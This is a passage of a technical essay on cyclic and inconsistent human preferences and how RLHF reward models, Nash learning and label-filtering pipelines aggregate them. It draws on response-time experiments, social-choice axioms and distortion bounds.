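They reanalysed two experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people judged each pair 48 times, and in the other, 30 people judged each pair 20 times in a brain scanner. They called a person's choice between two gambles fast if its average time was below that person's median. Participants violated weak stochastic transitivity on 20.56% of possible cycles in the larger experiment and 15.42% in the smaller one. Every choice was fast in 54.38% of the violations in the larger experiment and 90.25% of those in the smaller one.

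These shares would be more informative with a baseline, because if most of someone's choices in the set are fast, most of their cycles will consist of fast choices whatever causes the cycles. The paper's main argument uses a stricter test based on the whole distribution of response times.

Let $s$ be how strongly a person favours A over B on one occasion, so that they choose A when $s$ is positive and B when it is negative. Their underlying preference is the average of $s$ over many occasions. A person can choose A more often than B and still have an underlying preference for B. For example, if they mildly favour A ($s=1$) on 60% of occasions and strongly favour B ($s=-2$) on the other 40%, the average is $0.6-0.8=-0.2$.

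Response times can reveal this, because the strong preferences for B will produce fast choices. The method concludes that A is preferred only if, for every time limit, the person chooses A within the limit at least as often as they choose B within it. If speed depends only on the size of $s$, this means that $s$ is above $x$ at least as often as it is below $-x$, for every positive $x$. The average of $s$ is then

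$$\mathbb{E}[s]=\int_0^\infty \big[P(s>x)-P(s<-x)\big]\,dx\ \ge\ 0.$$

No assumption about the shape of the noise is needed, except that it averages out to zero.

The method also avoids treating many mixtures of consistent preferences as real cycles. Suppose one annotator uses the running example's three rankings on different days, with A > B > C on 40% of days, C > A > B on 40% and B > C > A on 20%. Each day, the options have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, in ranked order. The annotator chooses B over C on 60% of days, when B's utility is higher by 1, and C over B on the other 40%, when C's is higher by 2. The larger difference would make the choices of C faster, so the annotator wouldn't be classed as preferring B to C, and the majority cycle wouldn't count as real. More generally, the average of several utility functions is itself a utility function, so average strengths of preference can't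 form a cycle if each day's preferences come from a utility function.

| | 60 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles where the method settled every pair | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Share of those that were cyclic | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Share of weak stochastic transitivity violations confirmed | 19.24% | 39.58% |

The second row covers only the cycles that the method could settle. Multiplying the first two rows gives the rough share of all possible cycles that were confirmed, about 4% in the larger experiment and 8% in the smaller. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard these as lower bounds, since some of the unsettled cycles may be real too.

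They call the evidence conclusive, and say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain such cases. That is true of exact long-run frequencies and times, but the experiments provide only estimates from a few dozen choices. In the paper's example of a confirmed cycle, the participant faced each pair 20 times and made the three choices in the cycle 65%, 90% and 60% of the time. The 60% is 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. The procedure checks whether the estimated curves meet the condition, without allowing for sampling error in each pair, so some of the confirmed cycles may be due to chance.

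The method also relies on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no sign that inattention caused the cycles, since the rate of confirmed cycles was similar in the first and second halves of sessions. They also argue that distraction usually makes people slower. But someone who misperceives two slices of a wheel as equal may choose quickly and confidently every time. Researchers can use response times to help separate a steady tendency from random noise, but not to tell whether that tendency is a preference or a systematic mistake.

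In the most common confirmed cycles, a series of small trade-offs conflicts with the choice between the first and last options. For example, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, but then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize. Tversky looked for the reverse pattern, but in both patterns people weigh prize and chance differently when the differences between options are large.

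### Few cycles without stable preferences

A low number of cycles isn't evidence that someone has a utility function, since even choosing by coin toss produces a cycle in only a quarter of all sets of three options. Someone with no fixed preferences might instead form a new, random impression of both options in each comparison. In 2012 the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Uzi Segal proved that such a person produces a cycle among three options less than 30% of the time, no matter how their impressions of each option vary.

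Counting cycles reveals little, as the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues shows. Each student judged ten groups of three gambles 20 times each, so choosing by coin toss would produce about 50 cycles in 200. The students' counts ranged from 0 to 55. Participant 16, who failed the triangle test, had 29 and 46 cycles in the two cash sets. Another student had 55 cycles but passed easily. That student was choosing among gambles with equal expected value and may not have cared which one they got.

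In 2022 Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable asked people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, an area involved in valuing options, to choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. These participants reversed their choices more often than healthy people did, but their choices were still consistent with transitive, and so non-cyclic, preferences. A person who switches between different rankings can also pass such a test, so passing doesn't mean that someone has a single stable ranking for a reward model to learn.

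### From gambles to AI responses

The rates from these experiments don't apply directly to annotators, because the researchers arranged the gambles in small, even steps to encourage cycles, and nobody arranges a language model's responses this way. On the other hand, two responses can differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, which gives an annotator more criteria to switch between. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite studies that found frequent violations of transitivity in choices between sound systems, flights and software packages, which also have many attributes. The evidence they cite for hypothetical medical treatments is weaker.

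Direct measurements of how often individual people choose in cycles when judging AI responses are scarce, but we can still work out what rate to expect from noise. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses A, B, C and makes an independent mistake on each pair with probability $e$. A cycle appears if the only mistake is on A against C, or if that is the only pair without a mistake. The probability is

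$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e).$$

Two explanations fit the 68% agreement rate in the repeat study of ChatGPT users. If people have a real preference on every pair, the error rate $e$ is 0.2 and the cycle rate is 16%. If they have one on only 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, the average error rate is 0.32 and the expected cycle rate is 22%. If they have no preferences, it is 25%. A developer who found cycles in a fifth of cases could therefore infer very little about which explanation was right.

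Asking for all three comparisons twice would be much more informative. With $e=0.2$, an annotator with a consistent ranking would produce the same cycle both times less than 2% of the time, while one with truly cyclic preferences would do so about 26% of the time. Developers could also record response times, although for long answers these depend heavily on reading time.

Cycle rates are easier to collect for AI judges than for people, because a language model can answer every comparison as often as a researcher likes. But they describe the model and not the people whose preferences it is supposed to predict, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often people's preferences are cyclic. A model may contradict itself because it favours whichever response comes first, or because it makes systematic errors like those of the Qwen model that compared city populations. A developer who replaces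 annotators with an AI judge therefore needs to measure the judge's cycles separately.

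## Whether a pooled score respects agreement, majorities and welfare

Regardless of how much of one person's inconsistency is noise, annotators also disagree with each other, often for good reasons. A reward model combines their preferences into one ranking, so we can judge it as we would an election result. Voting theory has tests for whether a result respects shared preferences and majorities, and a measure of how well it serves people on average.

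### Unanimity and majority consistency

Unanimity, which economists call Pareto optimality, requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow the ranking given by majority preferences, provided those preferences contain no cycle. Neither requirement applies to the running example, because no pair has unanimous agreement and the majority preferences form a cycle.

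The standard fit passes the unanimity test if each response can take any score. Suppose every annotator ranks A above B. Anyone who prefers B to some third response must also prefer A to it, so A wins at least as often as B against every other response, and A always beats B. A therefore has the higher Borda score, and because the fitted scores follow the Borda order, A also gets the higher fitted score. This assumes that each annotator ranks consistently and that all pairs come up equally often.

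The fit fails the majority test even under those assumptions. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. A majority prefers blue to each of the other colours, but red gets the highest score. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) proves that Borda's rule still fails key tests with the penalty, although the penalty improves the properties of the rule behind Nash learning.

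### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

A real reward model can't give every response an arbitrary score, because it calculates scores from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that such a model can reverse a preference that every annotator shares, even if every annotator also judges by a weighted sum of the same features.

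In this small example, four answers have ratings out of 100 for accuracy and clarity. When comparing two answers, 80% of annotators always choose the more accurate one and the other 20% always choose the clearer one. The last column shows the best Bradley-Terry fit when all six pairs are compared equally often, with the first answer's score set to 0.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Fitted score |
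|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Revised | 41 | 81 | −0.02 |
| Detailed | 80 | 70 | 1.12 |
| Expert | 82 | 55 | 1.74 |

Every annotator prefers the revised answer to the simple one because it is more accurate and clearer, but the revised answer gets the lower score. The fit adds 0.018 for each point of accuracy and subtracts 0.039 for each point of clarity, although no annotator dislikes clarity.

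The negative weight on clarity comes mainly from the comparison between the expert and detailed answers. The expert answer wins 80% of the votes although it is only two points more accurate, because annotators who care about accuracy choose the more accurate answer however small the difference. Explaining that win by accuracy alone would require a large weight on accuracy, which would greatly exaggerate the expert answer's wins over the two simple ones. The expert answer is also 15 points less clear than the detailed one, so a negative weight on clarity fits the votes better.

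Each comparison's pull on the clarity weight equals the error in its predicted percentage times the difference in clarity. The model predicts that 49.5% of annotators prefer the revised answer to the simple one, when all of them do. Despite this large error, the pull is only $0.505\times1\approx0.5$, because the answers differ by one point in clarity. For the expert and detailed answers, the model predicts 65% instead of 80%, and the pull in the opposite direction is $0.149\times15\approx2.2$. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not change the result.

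The model applies the same weights to responses that nobody has compared, where the gap can be much larger than 0.02. Every annotator would prefer an answer rated 45 for accuracy and 100 for clarity to the simple answer, but the model would score it 0.69 lower. With $\beta=0.1$, training would multiply the odds of producing the simple answer rather than this better one by about 1,000.

Ge and colleagues prove their theorem for a wide family of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. They also propose a rule that passes both tests if each annotator's own ranking comes from some weighted sum of the features. The rule fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins, among those that a linear model can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. But the rule determines only the order of the responses, and policy training also requires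 the sizes of the gaps between their scores.

### More flexible models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a more flexible reward model can still have the problem. They keep the same kind of annotators but let the score be a polynomial in the features. For every degree, they construct a set of responses on which the best fit fails both tests, using 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Two groups each value one of two qualities, yet the best fit lowers the score when either quality rises. They also prove that neural networks with one hidden layer, of any fixed width of at least two and with suitable limits on their parameters, can fail the unanimity test.

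A large enough model can respect unanimity on any given dataset by scoring every response separately, but every model violates unanimity on some dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. But the theorems don't show how often such datasets occur, and in the proofs the model reverses a unanimous preference between two almost identical responses.

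Changing the data can help more. We can picture each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other in feature space. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the arrows point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, the best linear fit respects every unanimous preference, including those between responses outside the data. The only other requirement is that at least two annotators weigh the features differently. With such data, each annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the size of the model's weights and their angle to the annotator's own. If the model penalised a change that everyone liked, turning its weights towards that change could bring them closer in angle to every annotator's, which would lower the loss.

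The lengths of the differences matter as well as their directions. Hollender and Kraiczy give a case with uniform directions but unequal lengths in which the fit reverses a unanimous preference. In the example with four answers, scaling every difference to the same length ranks the revised answer above the simple one again. Clarity still gets a slightly negative weight because the differences cover only a few directions, but the weight on accuracy is now more than 30 times as large. A developer can easily scale the differences, but covering every direction may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

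Even ideal data doesn't guarantee majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether a developer should want it here. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the model to adopt the first set completely. If a few annotators then moved from the first set to the second, the model would have to switch completely too.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, than when they are thousands of annotators, who seldom all agree. If the 80% and 20% in the example are the weights of two principles, training would favour an answer that is worse on both.

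### What it costs to impose the tests

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026), Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy measure how far a linear model falls short of passing both tests. They add a separate adjustment to each response's linear score and find the smallest total adjustment that puts the preferred response ahead by a fixed margin in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majorities form cycles, they first drop enough of the non-unanimous ones to break the cycles. They also point out an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say it can be corrected without affecting the theorem.

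With $m$ responses, the smallest total is at most the margin times $m^2/4$, and some cases need at least half that. The developer chooses the margin and can therefore make this bound as small as they like. A total of zero is more informative because it means a linear model can pass both tests without any adjustment.

The adjustments apply only to responses in the data, so a new response gets just its linear score. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also penalises the linear part for each preference it fails to match by the required margin. They tested it on data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. For samples of 500 questions, the table shows the share of preferences that each model's linear scores reversed.

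| Preferences reversed | Linear Bradley-Terry | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 17.5% | 1.4% |

The Bradley-Terry column suggests that the method reverses about 1 in 45 unanimous preferences among real annotators, though "unanimous" here means only that five people agreed. The comparison favours the new method because it is fitted directly to the majority preferences that the table counts, while Bradley-Terry is fitted to vote shares. The researchers also calculated the rates on the same preferences they used for fitting. A model with 768 features can match many preferences by coincidence, so it may do less well on new statements.

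### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Developers can also change the labels by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This turns Borda's rule into Copeland's, which counts majority wins, so an 80% win counts the same as a 51% win.

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model fitted to majority labels passes the majority test whenever it can represent the majority ranking. In the example with accuracy and clarity, all six labels favour the more accurate answer, so a positive weight on accuracy alone fits them. But majority labels don't record which majorities were unanimous. When a linear model can't match every majority, a rule that uses only these labels can't give priority to the unanimous ones. Ge and colleagues prove that every such rule sometimes reverses a unanimous preference.

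In the running example, majority labels give A, B and C the same score, so training leaves the starting model's probabilities unchanged. If C's share against A drops from 60% to 49%, A wins both its contests, B wins one and C wins none. The labels no longer contradict each other, so the gaps between the scores grow until training stops or a penalty on large scores limits them. With wide enough gaps, the policy goes from giving each response a third of the time to giving A almost every time. Under the usual fit to vote shares, the same change raises A's Borda score only from 0.60 to about 0.66.

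In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to explain why standard training works well in practice even though it fails the majority test. They point out that most datasets contain at most one label for each pair. Every "vote share" is then 0% or 100%, so the standard fit already behaves like Copeland's rule. They prove that, under this condition, the fit follows the majority ranking if there is one and gives the highest score to any response that beats all the others. If a pair has several labels, the developer can restore this result by replacing them with the majority's choice.

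With one label per pair, however, the "majority" is a single annotator. Suppose that, for each pair of colours, we pick one of the five people ranking them at random to judge it. Blue beats both other colours 36% of the time, and red does so 40% of the time. In the other 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three colours tie. The fit is faithful to the labels every time, but blue is less likely to win than red, even though most people put blue first.

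The theorem also lets each response take any score, but a neural network gives similar responses similar scores, so across thousands of prompts it will partly average their single labels. These averages resemble vote shares, which brings back Borda's rule. A simpler explanation for the success of standard training is that annotators often agree. Halpern and colleagues describe the approach as successful on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and on such tasks most reasonable rules choose the same response.

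Xiao and colleagues also argue that tests designed for elections don't fully suit a language model, which produces a range of responses rather than one winner. They propose three further requirements for how the model's probabilities should match people's preferences. Standard training meets two but fails the third, which concerns fairness between groups.

### How vote shares hide strength of preference

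A rule could follow every majority and still serve people badly, because a vote doesn't record how much the voter cares. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 0.1, while the other 40% prefer B by 0.5. On average, B is better by $0.4\times0.5-0.6\times0.1=0.14$. If we swap the strengths, A is better by 0.26. If everyone votes for what they prefer, A gets 60% of the votes either way.

Noise helps a little, since people who care more make fewer mistakes. Suppose each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability

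$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_A-u_B)\big),$$

where $\eta$ measures how sharply choices follow utility. It plays the role of $k$ in the Boltzmann formula, with the same value for everyone. With $\eta=10$, the first population above gives A only 44% of the votes and the second gives it 70%, so the votes favour the better option in both. But other pairs of populations remain impossible to tell apart.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Votes for A | A's average advantage |
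|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 50%, by 0.5 | 50%, by 0.135 | 60% | 0.18 |
| Second population | 70%, by 0.18 | 30%, by 0.9 | 60% | −0.14 |

In the second population, the people who prefer B vote for it almost every time. They would do the same if they preferred it by only 0.5, so much of the strength of their preference doesn't affect the votes. If the probability of a vote rose linearly with the difference in utility, we could work out the average difference from the vote shares. But the logistic curve flattens out, so strong preferences get too little weight.

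### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}},$$

taken over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 5 means that it can deliver as little as a fifth of the utility available. They assume unlimited comparisons from people who choose by the formula above.

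If each person answers only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

The bound is about 1.08 for $\eta=1$, 2.5 for $\eta=5$ and 5 for $\eta=10$. It is lowest when choices are noisiest, because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences.

An example with $\eta=10$ and a hundred responses shows where the $\eta/2$ comes from. About 9.1% of people value one response, Y, at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 90.9% value Y at 0 and every other response at 0.02. Against any other response, Y gets nearly all of its few supporters' votes and slightly less than half of everyone else's, which adds up to 50%. All the other pairs also split evenly, so the votes don't distinguish Y from the other responses. But Y's average utility is 0.091, which is $\eta/2=5$ times the 0.018 of any other response.

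| Method | Free to move from the starting model | Limited to a set KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | At least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ | At least exponential in $\eta$, or unlimited |
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |

Nash learning, which trains a policy that no rival beats on average, therefore has the best guarantee possible with one comparison per person. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as reward-model training. That distortion can be unlimited when the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently.

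A likely reason for the large difference in the last column is that Nash learning compares the policy only with rivals under the same limit. A reward model's scores depend on wins against the whole pool, including responses the policy can almost never produce.

These bounds are a strong argument for Nash learning if a developer wants to guard against the worst-case population, but they are less informative about ordinary populations. In the running example, suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. The method with the worse guarantee picks A, which has an average utility of 0.6, while the maximal lottery, which picks A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, averages only 0.5.

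The ratio also depends on where we set the zero of utility. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the example with Y would leave all the votes unchanged but reduce the ratio from 5 to about 1.1. A ratio of 5 is alarming if a utility of 0 means that a response is worthless, but much less so if even the worst response is quite useful.

Nobody knows $\eta$ for real annotators. One reading of the results from the study that asked ChatGPT users to judge the same pairs twice is that people choose their preferred answer 80% of the time. In that case, $\eta$ times the typical difference in utility is about 1.4. If a typical difference is a fifth of the full range, $\eta$ is about 7. The worst-case ratio would then be about 3.5 for Nash learning and roughly 7 or more for a reward model.

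### Broad acceptability and blandness

One defence of Borda's rule is that it picks the response with the highest average utility if each step down a person's ranking lowers their utility by the same amount. In the last calculation for the running example, the average utilities of A, C and B were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the same as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable over those with strong but narrower support. When people choose between colours, red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. If those two hate blue, red is a reasonable compromise, even though choosing it overrules a majority.

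The defence depends on the steps being roughly equal. Suppose the annotators who rank the responses C, A, B value A at 0.1 instead of 0.5. A's average falls to 0.44, and C, which averages 0.5, becomes the best choice. The rankings and votes don't change, so the fit still puts A first.

Critics object that a rule rewarding broad acceptance will favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this could help explain why some models feel like "the safe average", an effect people might otherwise attribute entirely to safety training.

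Other rules besides Borda's can also choose bland responses. Suppose a user asks for a poem, and the model can write a conventional one or one in any of three unusual styles. Each unusual style is the favourite of a third of people, and everyone ranks the conventional poem second. The conventional poem beats each of the others with two-thirds of the votes, so Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and Nash learning all choose it, although it is nobody's favourite.

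Whether that is a bad result depends again on how strongly people feel. If people value their favourite style at 1 and the other two at 0, each unusual poem has an average utility of one-third. The conventional poem is better on average if people value their second choice at more than a third of their first, and worse if they value it at less. A system with information about each user's favourite style could give everyone their favourite, for an average of 1, but no single ranking for the whole population can do that.

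## What forced consistency does in trained reward models

A reward model can mispredict people's votes because it fails to distinguish two responses, or because it distinguishes them but no set of scores fits the votes. Dong and colleagues separate these two kinds of error and argue that reducing one tends to increase the other.

### Splitting the error in two

A typical reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and calculates the score from that list. Responses with the same representation must get the same score. Write $\phi$ for the representation, $\bar p$ for the true share of votes that one response gets against another, and $\tilde p_\phi$ for the average of that share over all the pairs that $\phi$ can't tell apart from this one. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the loss of a model that predicts every vote share exactly. Any scores calculated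 from $\phi$ then satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^*=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction for every pair it can't tell apart, so only their average vote share affects how well that prediction fits.

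In Dong and colleagues' example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with two-thirds of the votes. Each response has two yes-or-no features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A representation that keeps only the first feature merges the first and third responses. The second response gets one-third of the votes against the first and two-thirds against the third, which averages to an even split. Equal scores fit that split perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison. A representation with both features distinguishes all three responses, so the embedding loss is zero. The best scores are still equal, but they cannot fit the cycle, so the agreement cost is 0.057.

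The total didn't change in that example, but it falls as the representation gets richer in the running example, where A beats B with 80% of the votes, B beats C with 60% and C beats A with 60%.

| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all three responses as the same | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 |
| Merges A and C | 0.064 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Distinguishes all three | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

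Adding detail to a representation can never raise the lowest achievable total error, because a model can still give the same scores as before. Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest representation can be worse than a medium-sized one, but their proof concerns lower bounds on the two errors and assumes that the scores' predictions stay within certain limits. Without those limits, a larger representation does worse only if training fails to find the best scores, for example because there are too few comparisons.

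The split still helps diagnose a model's error. A better language model should help if most of the error is embedding loss, but if most of it is agreement cost, the developer has to give up the single score, for instance by modelling groups of annotators separately or by using a model that represents cycles explicitly, like the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*.

### Jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues

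Dong and colleagues measured both errors on synthetic data and three sets of human judgements. For the synthetic data, they invented several types of annotator. Each type's utilities combined a general ranking, a cyclic part that varied between types, and noise. They described each item with a random string of binary digits, and keeping more digits gave a richer representation.

The human data were joke ratings from the Jester dataset, rankings of types of sushi, and judgements of chatbot dialogues from the MT-Bench benchmark. The researchers turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise vote shares and represented the items with pretrained sentence encoders. At each representation size, they grouped the items that the representation couldn't distinguish and fitted one Bradley-Terry score per group.

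As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. Dong and colleagues plot the two errors but don't give their values in the text, so the experiments show the direction of the change better than its importance. The minimum at an intermediate size also needs an explanation, since the lowest achievable total can't rise as detail is added. The fitting procedure may not have reached the best scores, or the larger representations may not have kept every distinction that the smaller ones made.

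In the Jester and sushi datasets, the same people judged many of the same items, so researchers can calculate the vote share for each comparison in a loop, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A. Ordinary reward-model data rarely allow this. One person's ratings or rankings can't form a cycle, so any cycles in these two datasets come from combining different people's judgements or from chance.

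These results are weak evidence of how much agreement with human judgements commercial reward models lose when forced to be consistent. Joke raters all answer the same question about short texts, whereas a commercial model scores long answers to widely varied prompts. Developers also usually train the whole language model on preferences, while the encoders here were fixed. MT-Bench is closer to commercial data, but if only a few people judged each pair, chance alone would make many cycle sums differ from zero.

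In another experiment on synthetic data, Dong and colleagues alternated between fitting scores and shifting the pool of responses towards high scorers. The total error rose over ten rounds. They prove that this process can settle only when every remaining response has the same score, since any difference would shift the pool again. This would also hold for perfectly consistent votes, because the pool would shrink towards the best response. The result therefore points to a risk from repeated training without a fixed starting model more than from contradictory votes.

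Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. The policy implies a score for each response, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and differences between these scores also cancel around a loop. Dong and colleagues prove a similar decomposition and lower bound for this method. (Their bound has a factor of 8 where the inequality they rely on gives 2, but the argument still works with the smaller number.)

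### How policy training magnifies small gaps

In the running example, the fitted score for A is only 0.27 higher than the score for C, although 60% of annotators prefer C. Policy training then multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Halpern and colleagues write this factor as $\exp(\beta r)$, so their $\beta=10$ is the same as $\beta=0.1$ here. At that setting, training multiplies the odds of A against C by $e^{2.7}$, or about 15, and the odds of A against B by about 220.

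This happens even when the votes don't contradict the model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) considers two responses, for which a reward model can match the votes exactly. The optimal policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. If the starting model produces each response half the time, the trained policy produces A with these probabilities:

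| Share who prefer A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At $\beta=1$ the policy reproduces the vote. At $\beta=0.1$ it produces the response that 40% of people prefer less than 2% of the time.

Favouring the majority this strongly can be justified if each user asks once, everyone cares equally and the system knows nothing about them. Always producing A then satisfies 60% of users, while matching the vote satisfies only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$. But a narrow policy is worse for someone who wants several ideas or needs several attempts at a hard problem. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives the example of a system that keeps trying synthetic geometry on a problem that requires coordinate geometry. If 40% of annotators prefer the approach that works, a policy that matches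 the vote would try it at least once in ten attempts 99% of the time, compared with only 16% at $\beta=0.1$.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures this narrowing by the chance that two sampled responses are the same. In the running example, that chance is 87% for the trained policy at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 36% for a policy that produces each response as often as annotators rank it first. According to the paper, the optimal policy isn't always more concentrated than human answers, since that depends on the reward, the starting model and the human answers. Limited data or imperfect training can also make a real system repetitive, so repetitive output doesn't prove that the objective caused it.

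Researchers disagree about whether the penalty for moving away from the starting model protects variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as the common way to preserve some of the original model's diversity, but also cites Wang and colleagues, who blame it for narrowing the political views that models express. The penalty slows the policy's movement, but the penalty for dropping a response can be small. With two equally likely responses and $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for never producing one of them is $0.1\times\log 2\approx0.07$. If the votes split 60 to 40, dropping the less popular one raises the average score by 0.20.

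Two proposed corrections change the training step. Soft Preference Learning, proposed in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, splits the penalty into a part that rewards varied output and a part that keeps the policy near the starting model. It weights the two parts separately, so a developer can encourage more variety without tying the policy more closely to the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that narrowing persists even when developers tune the penalty carefully, because training reinforces common outcomes more often than rare ones. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability.

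Neither correction recovers what the reward model has already lost. If the policy in the running example used the fitted scores at $\beta=1$, it would produce A 43% of the time, C 33% and B 25%. Its outputs would be much more varied, but it would still produce A more often than C, even though 60% of annotators prefer C to A.

### How developers clean contradictory labels

Many contradictions never reach the reward model because developers remove them first. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes several ways of doing this, such as merging the votes into one "gold" label, asking another annotator to break ties, or having annotators discuss each disagreement. These methods all assume that every comparison has one right answer. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, discarded 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better output.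 Its annotators had an explicit criterion for each comparison, which makes it more plausible that the disagreements were mistakes, though a criterion can still be open to interpretation.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. The researchers collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million. They began with about a million pairs. Human annotators checked some of these using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled others when given similar human-checked examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results and repeated the process eight times, concentrating on the kinds of comparison the model got wrong.

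The researchers filtered the rest of the data automatically. One filter kept a label if it matched the best reward model so far, and otherwise sent the pair to language models for a final judgement. Another kept a label only if it matched a reward model trained on human-checked data and also matched either the language models or the best reward model. The researchers also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding the pairs back.

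In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons didn't improve on the initial model, but adding filtered ones did. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model tested, which had 70 billion parameters. Including the reversed labels raised the average to 88.6%.

### A filter that agrees with the model

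Filtering labels by agreement with a reward model also makes the data look consistent, even if people's preferences were not. The remaining labels all match the order given by one set of scores, so they can't form a cycle.

Suppose a developer fitted scores to 100 votes on each pair in the running example, then removed or reversed every vote that disagreed with the scores.

| Pair | Original votes | Disagreeing votes removed | Disagreeing votes reversed |
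|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80–20 | 80–0 | 100–0 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 0–40 | 0–100 |
| C against A | 60–40 | 0–40 | 0–100 |

Removal deletes 140 of the 300 votes and leaves every pair unanimous. Reversal records all 100 annotators as preferring A to C, although 60 of them preferred C. A second reward model trained on either dataset could predict every label correctly.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues' pipeline is less crude than this, because language models reconsider many of the pairs on which a label and the reward model disagree. But language models produce cycles too. In tests on two public datasets, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a cycle rate of 10.8% for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

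Filtering also limits later methods, because a model that predicts a spread of scores or fits several types of annotator needs the minority votes that filtering deletes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that the way developers combine valid disagreements determines which interpretations remain available to the learning system.

### Whether the gains come from removing errors

Liu, Zeng and colleagues' experiments suggest that many of the labels they changed were mistakes. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checking improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools. Looking up a fact or running code corrects errors but shouldn't change anyone's taste. The smallest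 gain is less reliable, because the three datasets compared could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own.

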